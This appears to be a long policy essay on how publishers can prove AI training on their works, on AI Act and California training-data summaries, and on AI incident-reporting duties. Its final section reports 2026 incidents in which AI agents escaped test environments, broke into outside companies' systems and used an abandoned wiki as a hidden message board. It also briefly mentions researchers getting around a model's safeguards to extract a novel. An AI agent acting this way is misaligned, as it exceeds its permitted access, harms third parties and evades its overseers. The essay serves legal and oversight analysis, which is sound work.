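Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, found that tests frequently flagged items that had not been used in training but closely resembled items that had. They described an auditor who presents such a test to a judge, and a developer who discredits it by showing how often it wrongly flags similar items. News is especially prone to this problem because dozens of newspapers may print nearly the same agency report.

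### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose a test is known to catch 5% of used works and wrongly flag 1% of unused ones, and the developer used 10% of the works tested. Out of 10,000 articles, the developer used 1,000, and the test catches 50 of them. It also flags 90 of the 9,000 unused articles, so only 50 of its 140 flags, or about 36%, are correct.

An alarm is five times as likely for a used article as for an unused one, so it raises the probability of use from 10% to 36%. That may justify asking the developer a question, but no court should find an infringement on this evidence, because nearly two out of three alarms are false. The test also misses 950 of the 1,000 used articles, so a negative result is almost no evidence that an article was not used.

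These error rates are close to what a good test can achieve on single documents. Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, measured them on OLMo 2 1B, a small language model whose developer, the Allen Institute for AI, has published its training data and their exact order. They repeated a training stage of 50 billion tokens, inserting one document chosen at random from each of 7,814 pairs matched in source, length and difficulty. They could use the institute's own model as the comparison because both models otherwise received the same data in the same order. Zhang and colleagues say that a publisher cannot have such a counterfactual.

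The main results come from 4,832 pairs of papers, encyclopedia pages and forum posts that were new to the model. The researchers checked this by searching 8.3 tebibytes of earlier training data for shared passages of 40 words or more. Inserting a document once raised its average score by 0.0221 compared with its partner, which makes each token about 2% more probable on average. The effect is real, but it varies so much between documents that it can seldom show whether a particular document was inserted.

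The table shows how many inserted documents each version of the test caught when it flagged 1% of the documents that had not been inserted. The figures in the last column come from the arithmetic above, again assuming that the developer used 10% of the documents.

| Version of the test | Used documents caught | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|
| one threshold for all sources | 3.8% | 30% |
| the same, with scores standardised for each token | 8.8% | 49% |
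| a separate threshold for each source | 16.5% | 65% |
| standardised scores and separate thresholds | 31.4% | 78% |

The best version is much better than the first, though the researchers added it after seeing how the experiment worked. All four also rely on the exact comparison model. Without any comparison model, the tests did little better than guessing.

The experiment also confirmed that training on similar texts can raise a text's score. Scientific papers that the researchers never inserted gained 0.0421 because the model had trained on other papers from the same source. Training on a paper itself added only another 0.0232. If a model gets better at predicting a publisher's articles, the cause may therefore be training on competitors' articles.

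Repetition makes detection easier. When the researchers inserted papers between four and eight times each, the test detected most of them at the same 1% false alarm rate. But an article that appears eight times in the training data has probably appeared on several websites, and the developer may have taken it from any of them, which makes it harder to trace to the publisher's own site.

### Testing a whole archive

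A publisher with 50,000 articles can combine weak evidence from individual articles to test whether a developer used its archive at all. In the OLMo experiment, 13 matched pairs were enough to detect training on a collection in 80% of cases, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. The test needed 14 pairs with a comparison model that the institute had trained on the same data in a different order, and 87 with an earlier, published version of the model, which is easier to obtain.

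That would not be a problem for a newspaper that had the pairs. The calculation assumes that every published article has an equally good unpublished one on a similar subject, and that chance decided which was published. Newspapers do not normally work like this. The result also assumes a comparison model that closely resembles the one under test, which outsiders lack for commercial models. Larger models tend to memorise more than OLMo 2 1B, so single documents may be easier to detect in them, but the lack of comparable unpublished articles is a problem for models of any size.

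Because single results are unreliable, *Provable Training Data Identification for Large Language Models* (2025) controls the share of wrong identifications in a whole list. If that share is 10% and the list names 140 articles, about 14 of them are wrong. Such a list would be useful for negotiating a licence for the archive, but in court the developer would ask which 14 articles were wrongly identified. The method also still requires an estimate of how unused articles would have scored, and Zhang's objections apply to that estimate too.

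### Planted strings

A publisher can create the missing counterfactual before publication. Suppose it draws up a list of 1,000 random strings, picks one at random and hides it in the code of a web page, where crawlers find it but readers do not. After the developer releases a model, the publisher has the model score all 1,000 strings and ranks them by score. If the developer did not use the page, the planted string has the same 1 in 1,000 chance of ranking first as any other, so a first-place rank gives p = 0.001.

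Zhang and colleagues prove this for the general case. With N equally likely strings, of which the publisher plants one,

P(planted string ranks among the top k | page not used) ≤ k/N.

However a model behaves, at most k of the N strings can rank in its top k, so a string drawn at random is one of them with a probability of at most k/N. The publisher's draw provides all the randomness required for the proof, so nobody has to train another model.

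The probability that a developer is innocent after a test gives a p-value of 0.001 depends on how often a used string comes first and on the share of pages used, so it is not simply one in a thousand. Suppose a used string comes first in 30% of cases, an invented figure, and the developer used 10% of 10,000 pages, each with its own string. Then 300 used strings and 9 unused ones come first, so 97% of the alarms are right. A publisher with thousands of strings can expect a few false alarms, so it has to say in advance which string it will test, or demand a higher rank to make up for the number of attempts.

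For the proof to hold, the publisher must draw the string at random and be able to show this later, for example by depositing the list and the result with a notary. The string must also not spread, because if a blog copies the page with its hidden code, the developer may have obtained the string from the blog. A publisher can also plant a new string on the day its opt-out takes effect. If a model ranks that string first, it must have been trained on a copy made after the opt-out. An ordinary article from the archive cannot show this.

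The test's main weakness is that it can miss real use. A model that has processed a short string once will often not rank it first, and a developer that removes hidden text and random characters from its data will never train on the string. Repeating the string across a site should help the model memorise it, but also makes it easier to filter out. *Subtle Injection for Ground-truth Inference of LLM Training Data* (2026) reports that, for a model with seven billion weights and with strings in 10% of the material, a positive result at a 1% false-positive rate is 73 times as likely if the developer used the data as if it did not. That would be strong evidence, but the figure comes from simulations, and a real developer might clean its data more thoroughly than a simulated one.

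Watermarks spread a similar signal over the wording of a text. Software uses a secret key to divide the vocabulary into "green" and "red" words and slightly favours the green ones. A model trained on enough of this text will also produce too many green words, and the key's owner can calculate how unlikely that excess would be by chance. According to Zhang and colleagues, detection works even when only 5% of the training text carries the watermark. One newspaper could not supply 5% of a large model's training data, and few journalists would let software choose their words.

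A publisher also needs access to the model's probabilities to rank its strings. Anyone can compute them for a model with downloadable weights, but many commercial chatbots return only text. The AI Office could run the test on those chatbots because its evaluation powers extend to the weights, and it would not need to see the training data.

### Getting the text back out

The most persuasive evidence is a model that reproduces the work. This is called extraction, and it requires only a prompt that makes the model produce the text, without probabilities or a comparison model. Zhang and colleagues accept it as proof if the prompt is short or unrelated to the work and the output is long and hard to guess. Repeating a sentence from the prompt, or continuing "1 2 3 4" with "5 6 7 8", proves nothing because a model could do either without having been trained on that text.

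They put the chance of a false positive at roughly

number of prompts tried / number of plausible continuations.

Suppose an expert tries a million prompts and obtains 50 consecutive tokens of an article. Assume, very cautiously, that each token had only two plausible choices. There would then be 2^50 possible passages, or about 10^15, and the chance that any of the million prompts produced the right one by accident would be about one in a billion. The continuations are not equally likely, and nobody can count them exactly, but this matters little when the number of possible passages is so much larger than the number of prompts.

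AI models can reproduce some famous books almost in full. In 2025, researchers at Stanford and other universities found that Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised 42% of the first Harry Potter novel, meaning that it would complete 50-token passages correctly at least half the time. For *Sandman Slim*, a much less popular novel by Richard Kadrey, the share was 0.13%. In January 2026, Stanford researchers reported recovering 95.8% of the same Harry Potter novel almost word for word from a commercial model, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, after getting around its safeguards. They recovered 4% from OpenAI's GPT-4.1, because it eventually refused to continue.

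The low extraction figures do not prove that developers left the works out of their training data. A safeguard may make a model refuse to reproduce text it has memorised. A developer can also train on a book without using it often enough for the model to memorise it. In the OLMo experiment, a single use made each token only about 2% more probable, far too little for a model to recite a document. Extraction therefore works best for the owners of very popular works, whose text is on many websites. It will fail for the average local news report even if the developer copied the entire archive.

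A text that a model recites may also have come from a copy on another site, perhaps one without an opt-out. The output doesn't indicate which site the text was copied from or when.

### What courts had to go on

Model outputs have nevertheless become the standard evidence in lawsuits. The *New York Times* built much of its 2023 complaint against OpenAI and Microsoft on answers that closely resembled its articles (Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh, *Copyright in AI Pre-Training Data Filtering*, 2026).

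A German court has already accepted this kind of evidence. GEMA, which manages rights for composers and lyricists, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine well-known German songs, which ChatGPT returned largely word for word in reply to simple questions. In November 2025 the Munich Regional Court decided mainly in GEMA's favour. It ruled out coincidence because the lyrics were too long and complex, which is essentially the argument from the number of plausible continuations. It also held that a song memorised in the model's weights is a copy, and that the mining exception does not cover such copies.

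On that reasoning, GEMA did not have to show when OpenAI had collected the lyrics or whether an opt-out was in place. This helps rightsholders considerably, but only with works that a model will reproduce. Popular lyrics are among the easiest texts to extract because they are short and appear on countless websites.

In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a case in California, the authors obtained evidence from inside the company, through the disclosure that American courts require of both sides, that Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million book files from pirate libraries. They did not claim that its chatbot had given users copies of their books. In June 2025 the judge accepted training on books as fair use, the American exception for certain unauthorised uses, but Utsunomiya and colleagues note that he denied Anthropic summary judgment on the pirated copies. The company then agreed to pay $1.5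 billion, about $3,000 for each of almost half a million books.

None of the statistical tests could have produced this result. A list of downloaded files includes every book, even the obscure ones that no model reproduces, and shows where the copies came from. The publisher in the EU would like such a list too, but European courts generally order much less disclosure than American ones. The AI Office can demand records, but according to Kyrychenko and colleagues, its checks of how developers filter their data start from documentation that the developers write themselves, and go further only after someone has reported or detected an infringement.

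Sometimes the developer publishes the evidence. Robert Kneschke could show that LAION had processed his photograph because LAION's dataset lists the web addresses of the images. LAION wants others to use its data, but a commercial developer has a reason not to publish a similar list, since rightholders could use it as evidence in a lawsuit.

Like Company, the Hungarian publisher in the case against Google, had no chatbot output that recited one of its articles and no internal records from Google. Advocate General Szpunar was willing to presume that Google's Gemini chatbot had used the publisher's articles to answer users' questions, and he considered that part of the case admissible. He did not presume that Google had used the articles for training. This distinction makes sense as a matter of evidence, because a chatbot that summarises a recent article has probably just looked it up on the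 web, and can do so whether or not the article was in its training data. The Court of Justice had not yet ruled when he delivered his opinion.

Better evidence of training would not have been enough for Like Company's claim under the special right of press publishers, because that right covers online uses of their publications and, in Szpunar's view, training is not such a use. He also discusses whether EU law protects against training outside the Union, so a publisher that relies on ordinary copyright may have to show where the training took place, which server logs do not record.

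## Published summaries of training data

A list of the developer's training data would spare the publisher most of this investigation, and Article 53(1)(d) of the AI Act requires something fairly close to one. Every provider of a general-purpose model must publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content used to train it. Under Recital 107, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, the summary should help people with legitimate interests, including copyright holders, to exercise and enforce their rights. However, the same recital calls for a summary that is "generally comprehensive" rather than technically detailed, and for trade secrets to be protected.

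The AI Office had to turn this compromise into a template, which appears in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). Providers must use it even for models that anyone can download for free. The Commission meant the summaries to serve not only rightholders but also researchers, people whose personal data ended up in a model, and companies that build on someone else's model.

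### What providers have to fill in

In section 1, the provider names the model, gives the date it came onto the EU market and states when it last collected data. It also describes the kinds of content and the languages, and ticks one of three size bands for each type of data. For text, the bands are less than a billion tokens, one billion to ten trillion, and more than ten trillion. The top band no longer distinguishes much between models. Maynard found in *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal* that SmolLM3, an open model with only three billion weights, is in the same band as Google's Gemini 3 Pro.

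Section 2 lists the sources, and the level of detail depends on where the data came from:

| Source | What the provider must disclose |
|---|---|
| Public datasets | name and link for each large one, a general description of the rest |
| Data licensed from rightholders | whether it used any, and of what type |
| Other private datasets | names if publicly known, otherwise a general description |
| Pages it crawled itself | crawler names and behaviour, collection period, kinds of website, and the top 10% of domains by amount of content |
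| User data | whether it used chats or data from its other services, and which services |
| Synthetic data | the AI models that generated it |

The last field in this section covers all other data, such as books the provider scanned. In section 3, the provider describes how it respected opt-outs, including which protocols it honoured, and how it removed illegal content.

The list of domains is the most valuable part of the summary for the news publisher. If the publisher found its own domain there, and the provider's collection period began after the publisher opted out, it would have evidence of a breach from the provider itself, which server logs and membership tests cannot provide. If the domain were missing, the publisher could conclude much less, because the list is partial. A provider that crawls two million domains has to list only 200,000, and a small or medium-sized company can stop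 at 1,000. A newspaper with 50,000 articles would probably be among the 200,000, but a photographer's personal site probably would not.

The list also leaves out pages that reached the provider through Common Crawl, which counts as a public dataset. Providers must name a public dataset only if it is "large", meaning that it exceeds 3% of all the public data of its type that the provider used. If a provider used ten trillion tokens of public text, the threshold would be 300 billion tokens. At 100,000 tokens per book, a collection of three million books could go unnamed.

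The Commission did not require a list of individual works because it considered such a list to be more than a summary. For domains not listed in the summary, it recommends that providers tell rightholders on request whether they used content from a particular site, but providers are free to refuse. The AI Office checks whether a provider has filled in the template correctly but does not investigate individual works. A rightholder who sues must still prove in a national court that the developer used the work, as the Law Society of Ireland's *AI models must now set out training-data provenance* points out.

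### Before and after enforcement

The duty to publish a summary of training data applied to new models from 2 August 2025, and OpenAI released GPT-5 five days later. OpenAI described the model's training data in a single sentence, which mentioned public information, material from partners, and information from users and human trainers. Google and Mistral published similarly short descriptions for Gemini 3 and Mistral's 3-series models, according to Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025).

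For *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (2026), Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz searched for all published summaries in January 2026. They began with OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Mistral and xAI and found none. They found four elsewhere, from Hugging Face, the Swiss AI Initiative, the Polish project SpeakLeash and the image-generation company Bria AI. A fifth document, for Microsoft's Phi-4, resembled the template but was not presented as the required summary. At the time, Google and OpenAI told Euractiv that they were still working out the requirements.

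Two of the three researchers work at the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, which continued the count. The lab published its August figures five days after enforcement began, in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026). The December figures come from its online tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*.

| Date | Summaries found | Missing, in the lab's view | Found as a share of both |
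|---|---|---|---|
| 20 January 2026 | 4, plus the Phi-4 document | not counted | – |
| 7 August 2026 | 39 | 20 | 66% |
| early December 2026 | 80 | 46 | 63% |

The number of summaries doubled between August and December, but the share of models for which one was found did not rise, because providers also kept releasing models without summaries. Of the 46 missing summaries, 14 are for Google models, six for Anthropic's and four for OpenAI's.

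These totals are a rough measure of compliance. The lab had trouble finding the summaries. OpenAI's was on a general help page about the AI Act, and the researchers found some others by accident. No official register exists, so part of the growth must come from longer and better searching. Models that were on the market before August 2025 do not need a summary until August 2027. Microsoft has already published summaries for some of these, such as Phi-1 and Phi-2, which add to the total without showing that newer models comply.

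Deciding whether a summary is missing also takes judgement. Related models may share a summary if its content is identical, and a provider that modifies its own model need only describe the additional data. In August, OpenAI had published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for GPT-5.6 Sol. The lab acknowledged that OpenAI may not have had to publish a separate summary for Sol if it is built on Luna.

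The six large developers are a better test, because the researchers first looked for their summaries in January and found none. By early December, all six had published at least one. ByteDance, Tencent and DeepSeek had also published summaries, whereas in August MiniMax was the only Chinese company with one. Maynard attributed most of the earlier gaps to the 2027 deadline for older models. That deadline cannot explain missing summaries for GPT-5, Gemini 3 or Mistral's new models, which all came out after the duty began. Before the AI Office could impose fines, Maynard had already found summaries from OpenAI, Google and Meta, but none on the required template from Anthropic, Mistral or xAI. The approaching fines may have prompted some developers to publish, although the dates alone do not prove it.

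### How the lab grades a summary

Blankvoort and colleagues divided the template into 242 items, with the provider's name and its contact details, for example, counted separately. They scored each item 1 if sufficient, 0.5 if partly sufficient and 0 if not, and gave more weight to important items, such as the names of datasets. They then converted the weighted scores into two percentages, one for transparency and one for usefulness, and gave each a letter grade. Transparency covers whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct. Usefulness covers whether people can find the document, understand it and act on it.

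By early December, the lab had graded 64 of the 80 summaries. The table shows four providers of small or open models, followed by the six large developers.

| Provider | Summaries graded | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pleias | 2 | A to A+ | A+ |
| Swiss AI Initiative | 2 | B+ to A | A+ |
| OpenLLM France | 2 | A | B+ to A+ |
| Hugging Face | 1 | B+ | B+ |
| Google | 2 | C+ | C |
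| xAI | 2 | C to C+ | C |
| Mistral | 5 | C | C |
| OpenAI | 6 | C+ | D+ |
| Anthropic | 8 | C to C+ | D+ |
| Meta | 3 | C | D+ |

In *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) argue that if small teams can complete the form, well-funded laboratories can too. This is mostly fair, but the form was easier for the small teams. The lab ignores fields that do not apply, and neither Hugging Face nor the Swiss AI Initiative had crawled the web for the models in the January study. Bria, which got an A for usefulness, trained only on licensed data, and the template requires very little information about such data.

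A grade of C does not by itself mean that a provider broke the law. The researchers treat optional fields as compulsory to reward providers who disclose more than they must, and they chose the weights themselves. They admit that they did not test the method with rightholders, providers or the AI Office. The researchers also cannot see the training data, so they cannot check whether a summary is true, and a false but well-written one could get an A+.

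### The missing domains, versions and names

In August, the lab found that no provider had named the websites it crawled, although the template requires providers to list the top 10%. Publishers therefore lose their best chance of finding themselves in a summary. Reddit, which sued Anthropic in 2025 for allegedly scraping its users' comments, would have found no domains in Anthropic's summary.

Most providers said that they had used Common Crawl, but not which version. Common Crawl releases new versions of its archive periodically, and rightholders can search any given version for their sites. If a provider doesn't name the version it used, rightholders learn only that their work may have been in it, and not whether that work was collected before or after they opted out.

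Some providers, including Mistral, did not name their crawlers. Without the name, a publisher can neither exclude the crawler in robots.txt nor find its past visits in the server log.

Vague wording also prevents readers from telling what a company did for a particular model. Microsoft wrote that it "may use" certain methods to filter illegal content, and Anthropic wrote that it had collected "some data" up to a given date.

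The summaries contain some useful information. Maynard considers the answers about user data the most informative, because a company would be unlikely to advertise them. OpenAI and Meta both state that they train on data from their users. But this disclosure helps a user worried about privacy much more than it helps a newspaper.

### The case for a short summary

Providers' best argument for disclosing less is that the law requires only a "summary". Under Recital 107, they should avoid technical detail, and a developer's choice of data can be a valuable secret. The Commission accepted much of this argument. It does not ask providers for the proportions in which they mixed their sources, and it asks for little about licensed data because rightholders already know about their own contracts.

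The European Commission already limited the domain list to 10% to protect trade secrets, and its *General FAQ* confirms that the template is mandatory. A provider can reasonably keep its answers short, but protecting secrets does not seem to justify leaving a compulsory field empty.

Open Future also doubts that the lists contain much worth hiding. It expects the large developers' lists to be nearly identical, since all of them take whatever they can get from the public web. If so, competitors would learn little from them. I suspect that developers' reluctance to publish the lists has more to do with copyright lawyers, who might learn a good deal from them, than with competition.

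Rightholders think the Commission conceded too much. In *European Commission caves in to Big Tech to the detriment of authors* (2025), the European Federation of Journalists joined other media and creative groups in criticising the final template, after repeatedly calling for more detail.

By early December 2026, the AI Office was investigating whether the summaries comply with the Act, according to a Euractiv report that the AI Accountability Lab cites. An empty field in a summary is much easier to punish than a hidden breach of an opt-out, because anyone can notice it, the provider's name is on the model, and the published document is the proof. In the earlier example of a developer with a turnover of €10 billion, three of the four probabilities would rise to almost 1. If the chance of a sanction stays at 0.5, the expected penalty at the maximum fine grows from €3 million to €150 million.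 An actual fine might be much smaller, but filling in the form would still be cheaper for most providers.

### California's version

California's law on training data, AB 2013, took effect on 1 January 2026. Developers of generative AI must post a "high-level summary" covering 12 topics, including the sources or owners of their datasets, whether the datasets contain copyrighted material or personal information, and when the data was collected. The law covers systems released since January 2022, so unlike the EU's rules, it gives older models no grace period. But it provides no template and doesn't require a list of domains.

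*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes how legislators weakened an earlier draft of the bill after lobbyists objected that it would expose trade secrets and harm competition. The legislators replaced "a description" of the datasets with a high-level summary, allowed ranges instead of exact sizes and narrowed the bill to generative AI.

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had all posted the training data summaries that California requires by the time Shen and colleagues wrote in early 2026. OpenAI's briefly described broad categories of data. Google used one brief statement for all its generative AI services and acknowledged that the datasets may include copyrighted material and personal information. Anthropic's was the most detailed, but Shen and colleagues judged none of the three specific enough to protect anyone's copyright or personal data.

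At about the same time, Blankvoort and colleagues looked for these companies' European summaries but found none. California could already enforce its law and the AI Office could not, which may explain the difference. But California also asked for much less, so the comparison does not prove that enforcement made the companies publish.

xAI, the developer of the Grok chatbot, sued on 29 December 2025. It argues that California is forcing it to speak, in breach of the First Amendment, that the law is too vague, and that making it publish trade secrets amounts to taking its property without compensation. California replies that the summaries are factual product information and that xAI has not identified a single secret it would have to reveal. xAI has meanwhile posted a disclosure of its own, which names only broad groups of data, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies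 to reveal their training data?*

In March 2026, District Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continues. He saw "a distinct possibility" that xAI would win, according to MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026), but to get a suspension the company had to show that it was likely to win. He objected to xAI's "generalizations and hypotheticals", according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026). The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, heard xAI's appeal on 18 November and had not published a decision by 28 November. It will decide only whether to suspend the law for now. The district court has paused the main case, and developers must still publish their summaries.

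California can argue in its defence that the burden on xAI is light because the summaries are so general. That also makes them less useful to rightholders, since an illustrator cannot learn from such a summary whether Grok trained on her drawings. Requiring more detail would help her but would also strengthen xAI's trade secret claim.

### Three disclosure fallacies

Shen and colleagues at Stanford consider this a problem with data transparency laws in general. They identify three fallacies, each of which overlooks a gap between what such a law promises and what it does.

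The specification gap is the difference between a law's purpose and the information it requires. A rightholder who wants to know whether a developer used a particular work needs membership access, which means she can submit the work and receive a yes or no. She cannot find this out from a description of the datasets, however carefully the developer writes it.

The European results support this, except where a provider names a public dataset. Anyone can download such a dataset and search it for a work, which comes close to membership access. The provider may have filtered the work out before training, but a rightholder who finds it at least knows that it was in the dataset. Rightholders could search Common Crawl in the same way if providers named the version. For private datasets and pages that the provider crawled itself, the summary gives the rightholder nothing to search. The Commission's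 recommendation that providers answer questions about individual domains would help here only if it were binding.

What companies disclose can fall short of what the law requires. Shen and colleagues compare summaries of AI training data with American food labels. In 1994, random samples showed that 48% of products misstated their vitamin A and C content, yet from 1998 to 2008 the Food and Drug Administration obtained only two court injunctions over misleading labels. California's AB 2013 names no enforcement agency, so the likely route is the state's general law on unfair competition, with penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. A private plaintiff would have to show that she lost money because of the missing disclosure, not because of the training. Full disclosure can also expose a developer to copyright claims like those that Anthropic paid to settle, so a developer that considers only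 money has good reason to disclose as little as possible.

The EU has an enforcement agency and much larger fines, and all six large developers had published summaries there by early December, at least three of them before fines were possible. This suggests that the gap can narrow, but most of the summaries still have too little detail to be usable. The prospect of fines seems to have had more effect on whether developers publish a summary than on what they put in it.

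Even accurate and complete summaries may change nothing, which Shen and colleagues call the impact gap. Disclosure works only if readers understand it, have alternatives to choose from, and put pressure on companies through their choices. It can also have perverse effects. When American food producers had to declare sesame as an allergen, more products listed it, because declaring too much carried less risk than declaring too little. Google's statement that its datasets may include copyrighted material seems similar, since it covers almost every case and a particular author learns nothing from it.

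It is too early to judge the impact in Europe, because the large developers' summaries are only months old and the main copyright cases began before the summaries existed. Customers who object to a developer's data practices can use alternatives such as the Swiss AI Initiative's Apertus models, though these may not replace a leading commercial model for demanding work. If Open Future is right that the large developers all use the same public web, comparing their summaries would not help customers choose between them. Open Future would still want the lists, because they could support an argument for sharing AI profits with those who maintain the public sources AI depends on.

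Shen and colleagues recommend writing disclosures for journalists, researchers and other intermediaries, since few consumers will read them. The AI Accountability Lab is already one such intermediary, with modest results so far. In January, it asked the four providers with labelled summaries to discuss its findings, and only the Swiss AI Initiative had replied when the researchers wrote their paper. The initiative accepted the criticisms and promised to take them into account next time, but its summary for Apertus v1.5 received a B+ for transparency, down from an A.

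## Reporting AI incidents to the authorities

Every new general-purpose model needs a training-data summary, so anyone can notice when one is missing. An incident report is due only after something has gone wrong, so if a developer files nothing, the authority cannot tell whether the developer had no incidents or failed to report one.

Laws that require AI incident reports are recent. In July 2025, only China and the EU required incident reporting for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). California followed in January 2026 with SB 53, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027. The first real test of mandatory reporting came in the summer of 2026, when several developers' AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own, using tools such as a web browser) got into other companies'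 computer systems during evaluations.

### From an event to a report

Suppose a developer tests a new agent, and the agent enters an outside company's server that it was supposed to leave alone. The developer's monitoring has to record this and raise an alarm. An engineer then decides whether the alarm points to a software bug or a real incident. If it looks real, lawyers compare the facts with the legal definition of an incident, and the developer files a report only if the lawyers conclude that the facts fit. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has similar stages, from "detection and triage" through investigation to "external reporting".

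The authority sees only the incidents that a developer detects, judges reportable and reports. Suppose developer A has 50 possible incidents in a year. Its monitoring catches 80% of them, and its lawyers consider one in ten of those reportable, so it files four reports. Developer B has 200 possible incidents but catches only 10%. Its lawyers also consider one in ten of those reportable, so it files two. B has four times as many possible incidents as A but files half as many reports, so an authority that used report counts to decide which company to inspect would wrongly choose A.

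Investigating an incident can delay reporting it. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) describes how OpenAI discovered that one of its agents had breached the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The company waited a month before telling the Australian government, and then wrote to a general public inbox. It later apologised and admitted that it should have shared preliminary findings before finishing its internal investigation.

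European data protection law deals with this problem better. An organisation that suffers a personal data breach must notify the authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, where feasible, and can supply the details in phases, as HSF Kramer's *When an AI agent escapes the sandbox* (2026) explains. The organisation has this duty even if somebody else's AI agent caused the breach.

The lawyers also have a reason to read the definition narrowly, because a report can look like a confession. Hennis (2026) points out in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* that the EU's Code of Practice tries to remove this fear by stating that a report "is not an admission of wrongdoing". He also notes that the Code includes a wider category, near misses, that the AI Act doesn't mention. Signatories must consider near misses when they reassess their models' risks, but they don't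 have to report them. A developer may therefore have records of worrying events that the AI Office won't see unless it asks for them.

### Triggers, deadlines and penalties

Article 55 of the AI Act applies to the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act calls models "with systemic risk". Their providers must monitor and record serious incidents and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay", according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. Because monitoring is part of the duty, a provider that does it very poorly may already be in breach, but the AI Office would first have to find out how poor the monitoring is.

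Article 73 separately requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as certain hiring software, to report incidents to national authorities. This duty will have little practical effect before December 2027, when most rules for these systems start to apply.

Both articles rely on the same definition, which DLA Piper (2025) reproduces. A serious incident is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of four outcomes:

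- a person's death or serious harm to their health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes the reporting duty as an early warning system. This only partly fits the definition of a reportable incident, which requires a harmful outcome to have already occurred. Reports can therefore only help prevent later accidents.

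California's SB 53 uses a different term, "critical safety incident", and the New York and Illinois laws have essentially the same definition. The table compares the four duties. Its deadlines for high-risk systems come from *EU AI Act serious incident reporting*, a guide for software developers.

| Duty | Trigger | Deadline | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 55 | serious incident | without undue delay | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
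| AI Act, Article 73 | serious incident | 15 days; 10 after a death; 2 for the gravest categories | set by each member state |
| SB 53 (California) | critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act (New York, from 2027) | essentially the same as in California | 72 hours | $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations |

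Signatories of the Code of Practice have also accepted fixed deadlines for reporting incidents under Article 55. The deadlines are five days for cybersecurity breaches and 15 days for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*.

The American penalties are small for large developers. A $1 million penalty is 0.01% of annual turnover for a developer with a turnover of $10 billion. The short deadlines are also less strict than they look, because they generally start when the company becomes aware of the incident, and usually only the company knows when that was.

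### Who noticed the incidents of 2026

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into part of its systems. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company detected the intrusion itself and reported it to law enforcement, but could not identify the model behind it. Five days later, OpenAI announced that the agents were its own and had left a closed test environment during an evaluation of their hacking abilities. According to HSF Kramer's account, which draws on both companies' statements, OpenAI learned of the problem only after Hugging Face disclosed it.

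OpenAI then filed a report with the AI Office, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. The reporting duty worked here, but only because the victim had noticed the attack and published what it knew. If the agents had entered the systems of a less attentive company, OpenAI might have had nothing to report.

On 30 July, Anthropic announced that some of its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. The next day, a Commission official told reporters that OpenAI and Anthropic had both informed the Commission privately before their incidents became public (Foo, 2026, Reuters). Press coverage of Anthropic's case mentions this briefing and the documents the company later supplied voluntarily, but no formal incident report.

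Matias and Zhang (2026) write in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that after the OpenAI case, developers quickly identified similar incidents that nobody had previously discovered or disclosed. If developers found some of these incidents only because they went looking, ordinary monitoring had missed them, and an earlier reporting deadline would have made no difference.

One of Google's Gemini models accessed three companies' systems while an outside laboratory was testing the model. According to Fischer and Presta, Google waited nearly two months to tell the public, and did so only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for a comment. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reported that Google confirmed the incident on 18 September. Neither article mentions a formal report to the AI Office, but Google may still have filed one.

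A Commission spokesperson confirmed that there was no formal report in the case of RubyGems, an online registry from which programmers download software. On 11 September, independent security researchers revealed that OpenAI's agents had targeted the registry in May, and claimed that the agents had tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI replied that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it could not confirm the researchers' claim.

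Soares calls the missing RubyGems report "required", but whether it was depends on whose account is right. If the agents only retrieved public information, the event was hardly a serious incident. The researchers could see what reached the registry, but OpenAI has the records of what the agents were trying to do.

In a fifth case, it is unclear whether a report exists at all. Outside researchers found that OpenAI's agents had used an abandoned German-language wiki as a message board for two months and written about 18,000 posts. In early September, The Next Web reported that the Commission had confirmed receiving OpenAI's incident report on the wiki, but later that month Euractiv reported that OpenAI had not reported the incident. There is no public register of reports to show which account is correct.

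GovAI's policy brief *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* observes that the public learned of the recent incidents only from independent researchers, government evaluators, the AI companies and the companies that their agents had breached, not from mandatory reports to authorities. This is partly because such reports are confidential, so an authority can know of an incident long before the public does. But outsiders noticed the Hugging Face, wiki and RubyGems incidents before OpenAI said anything publicly.

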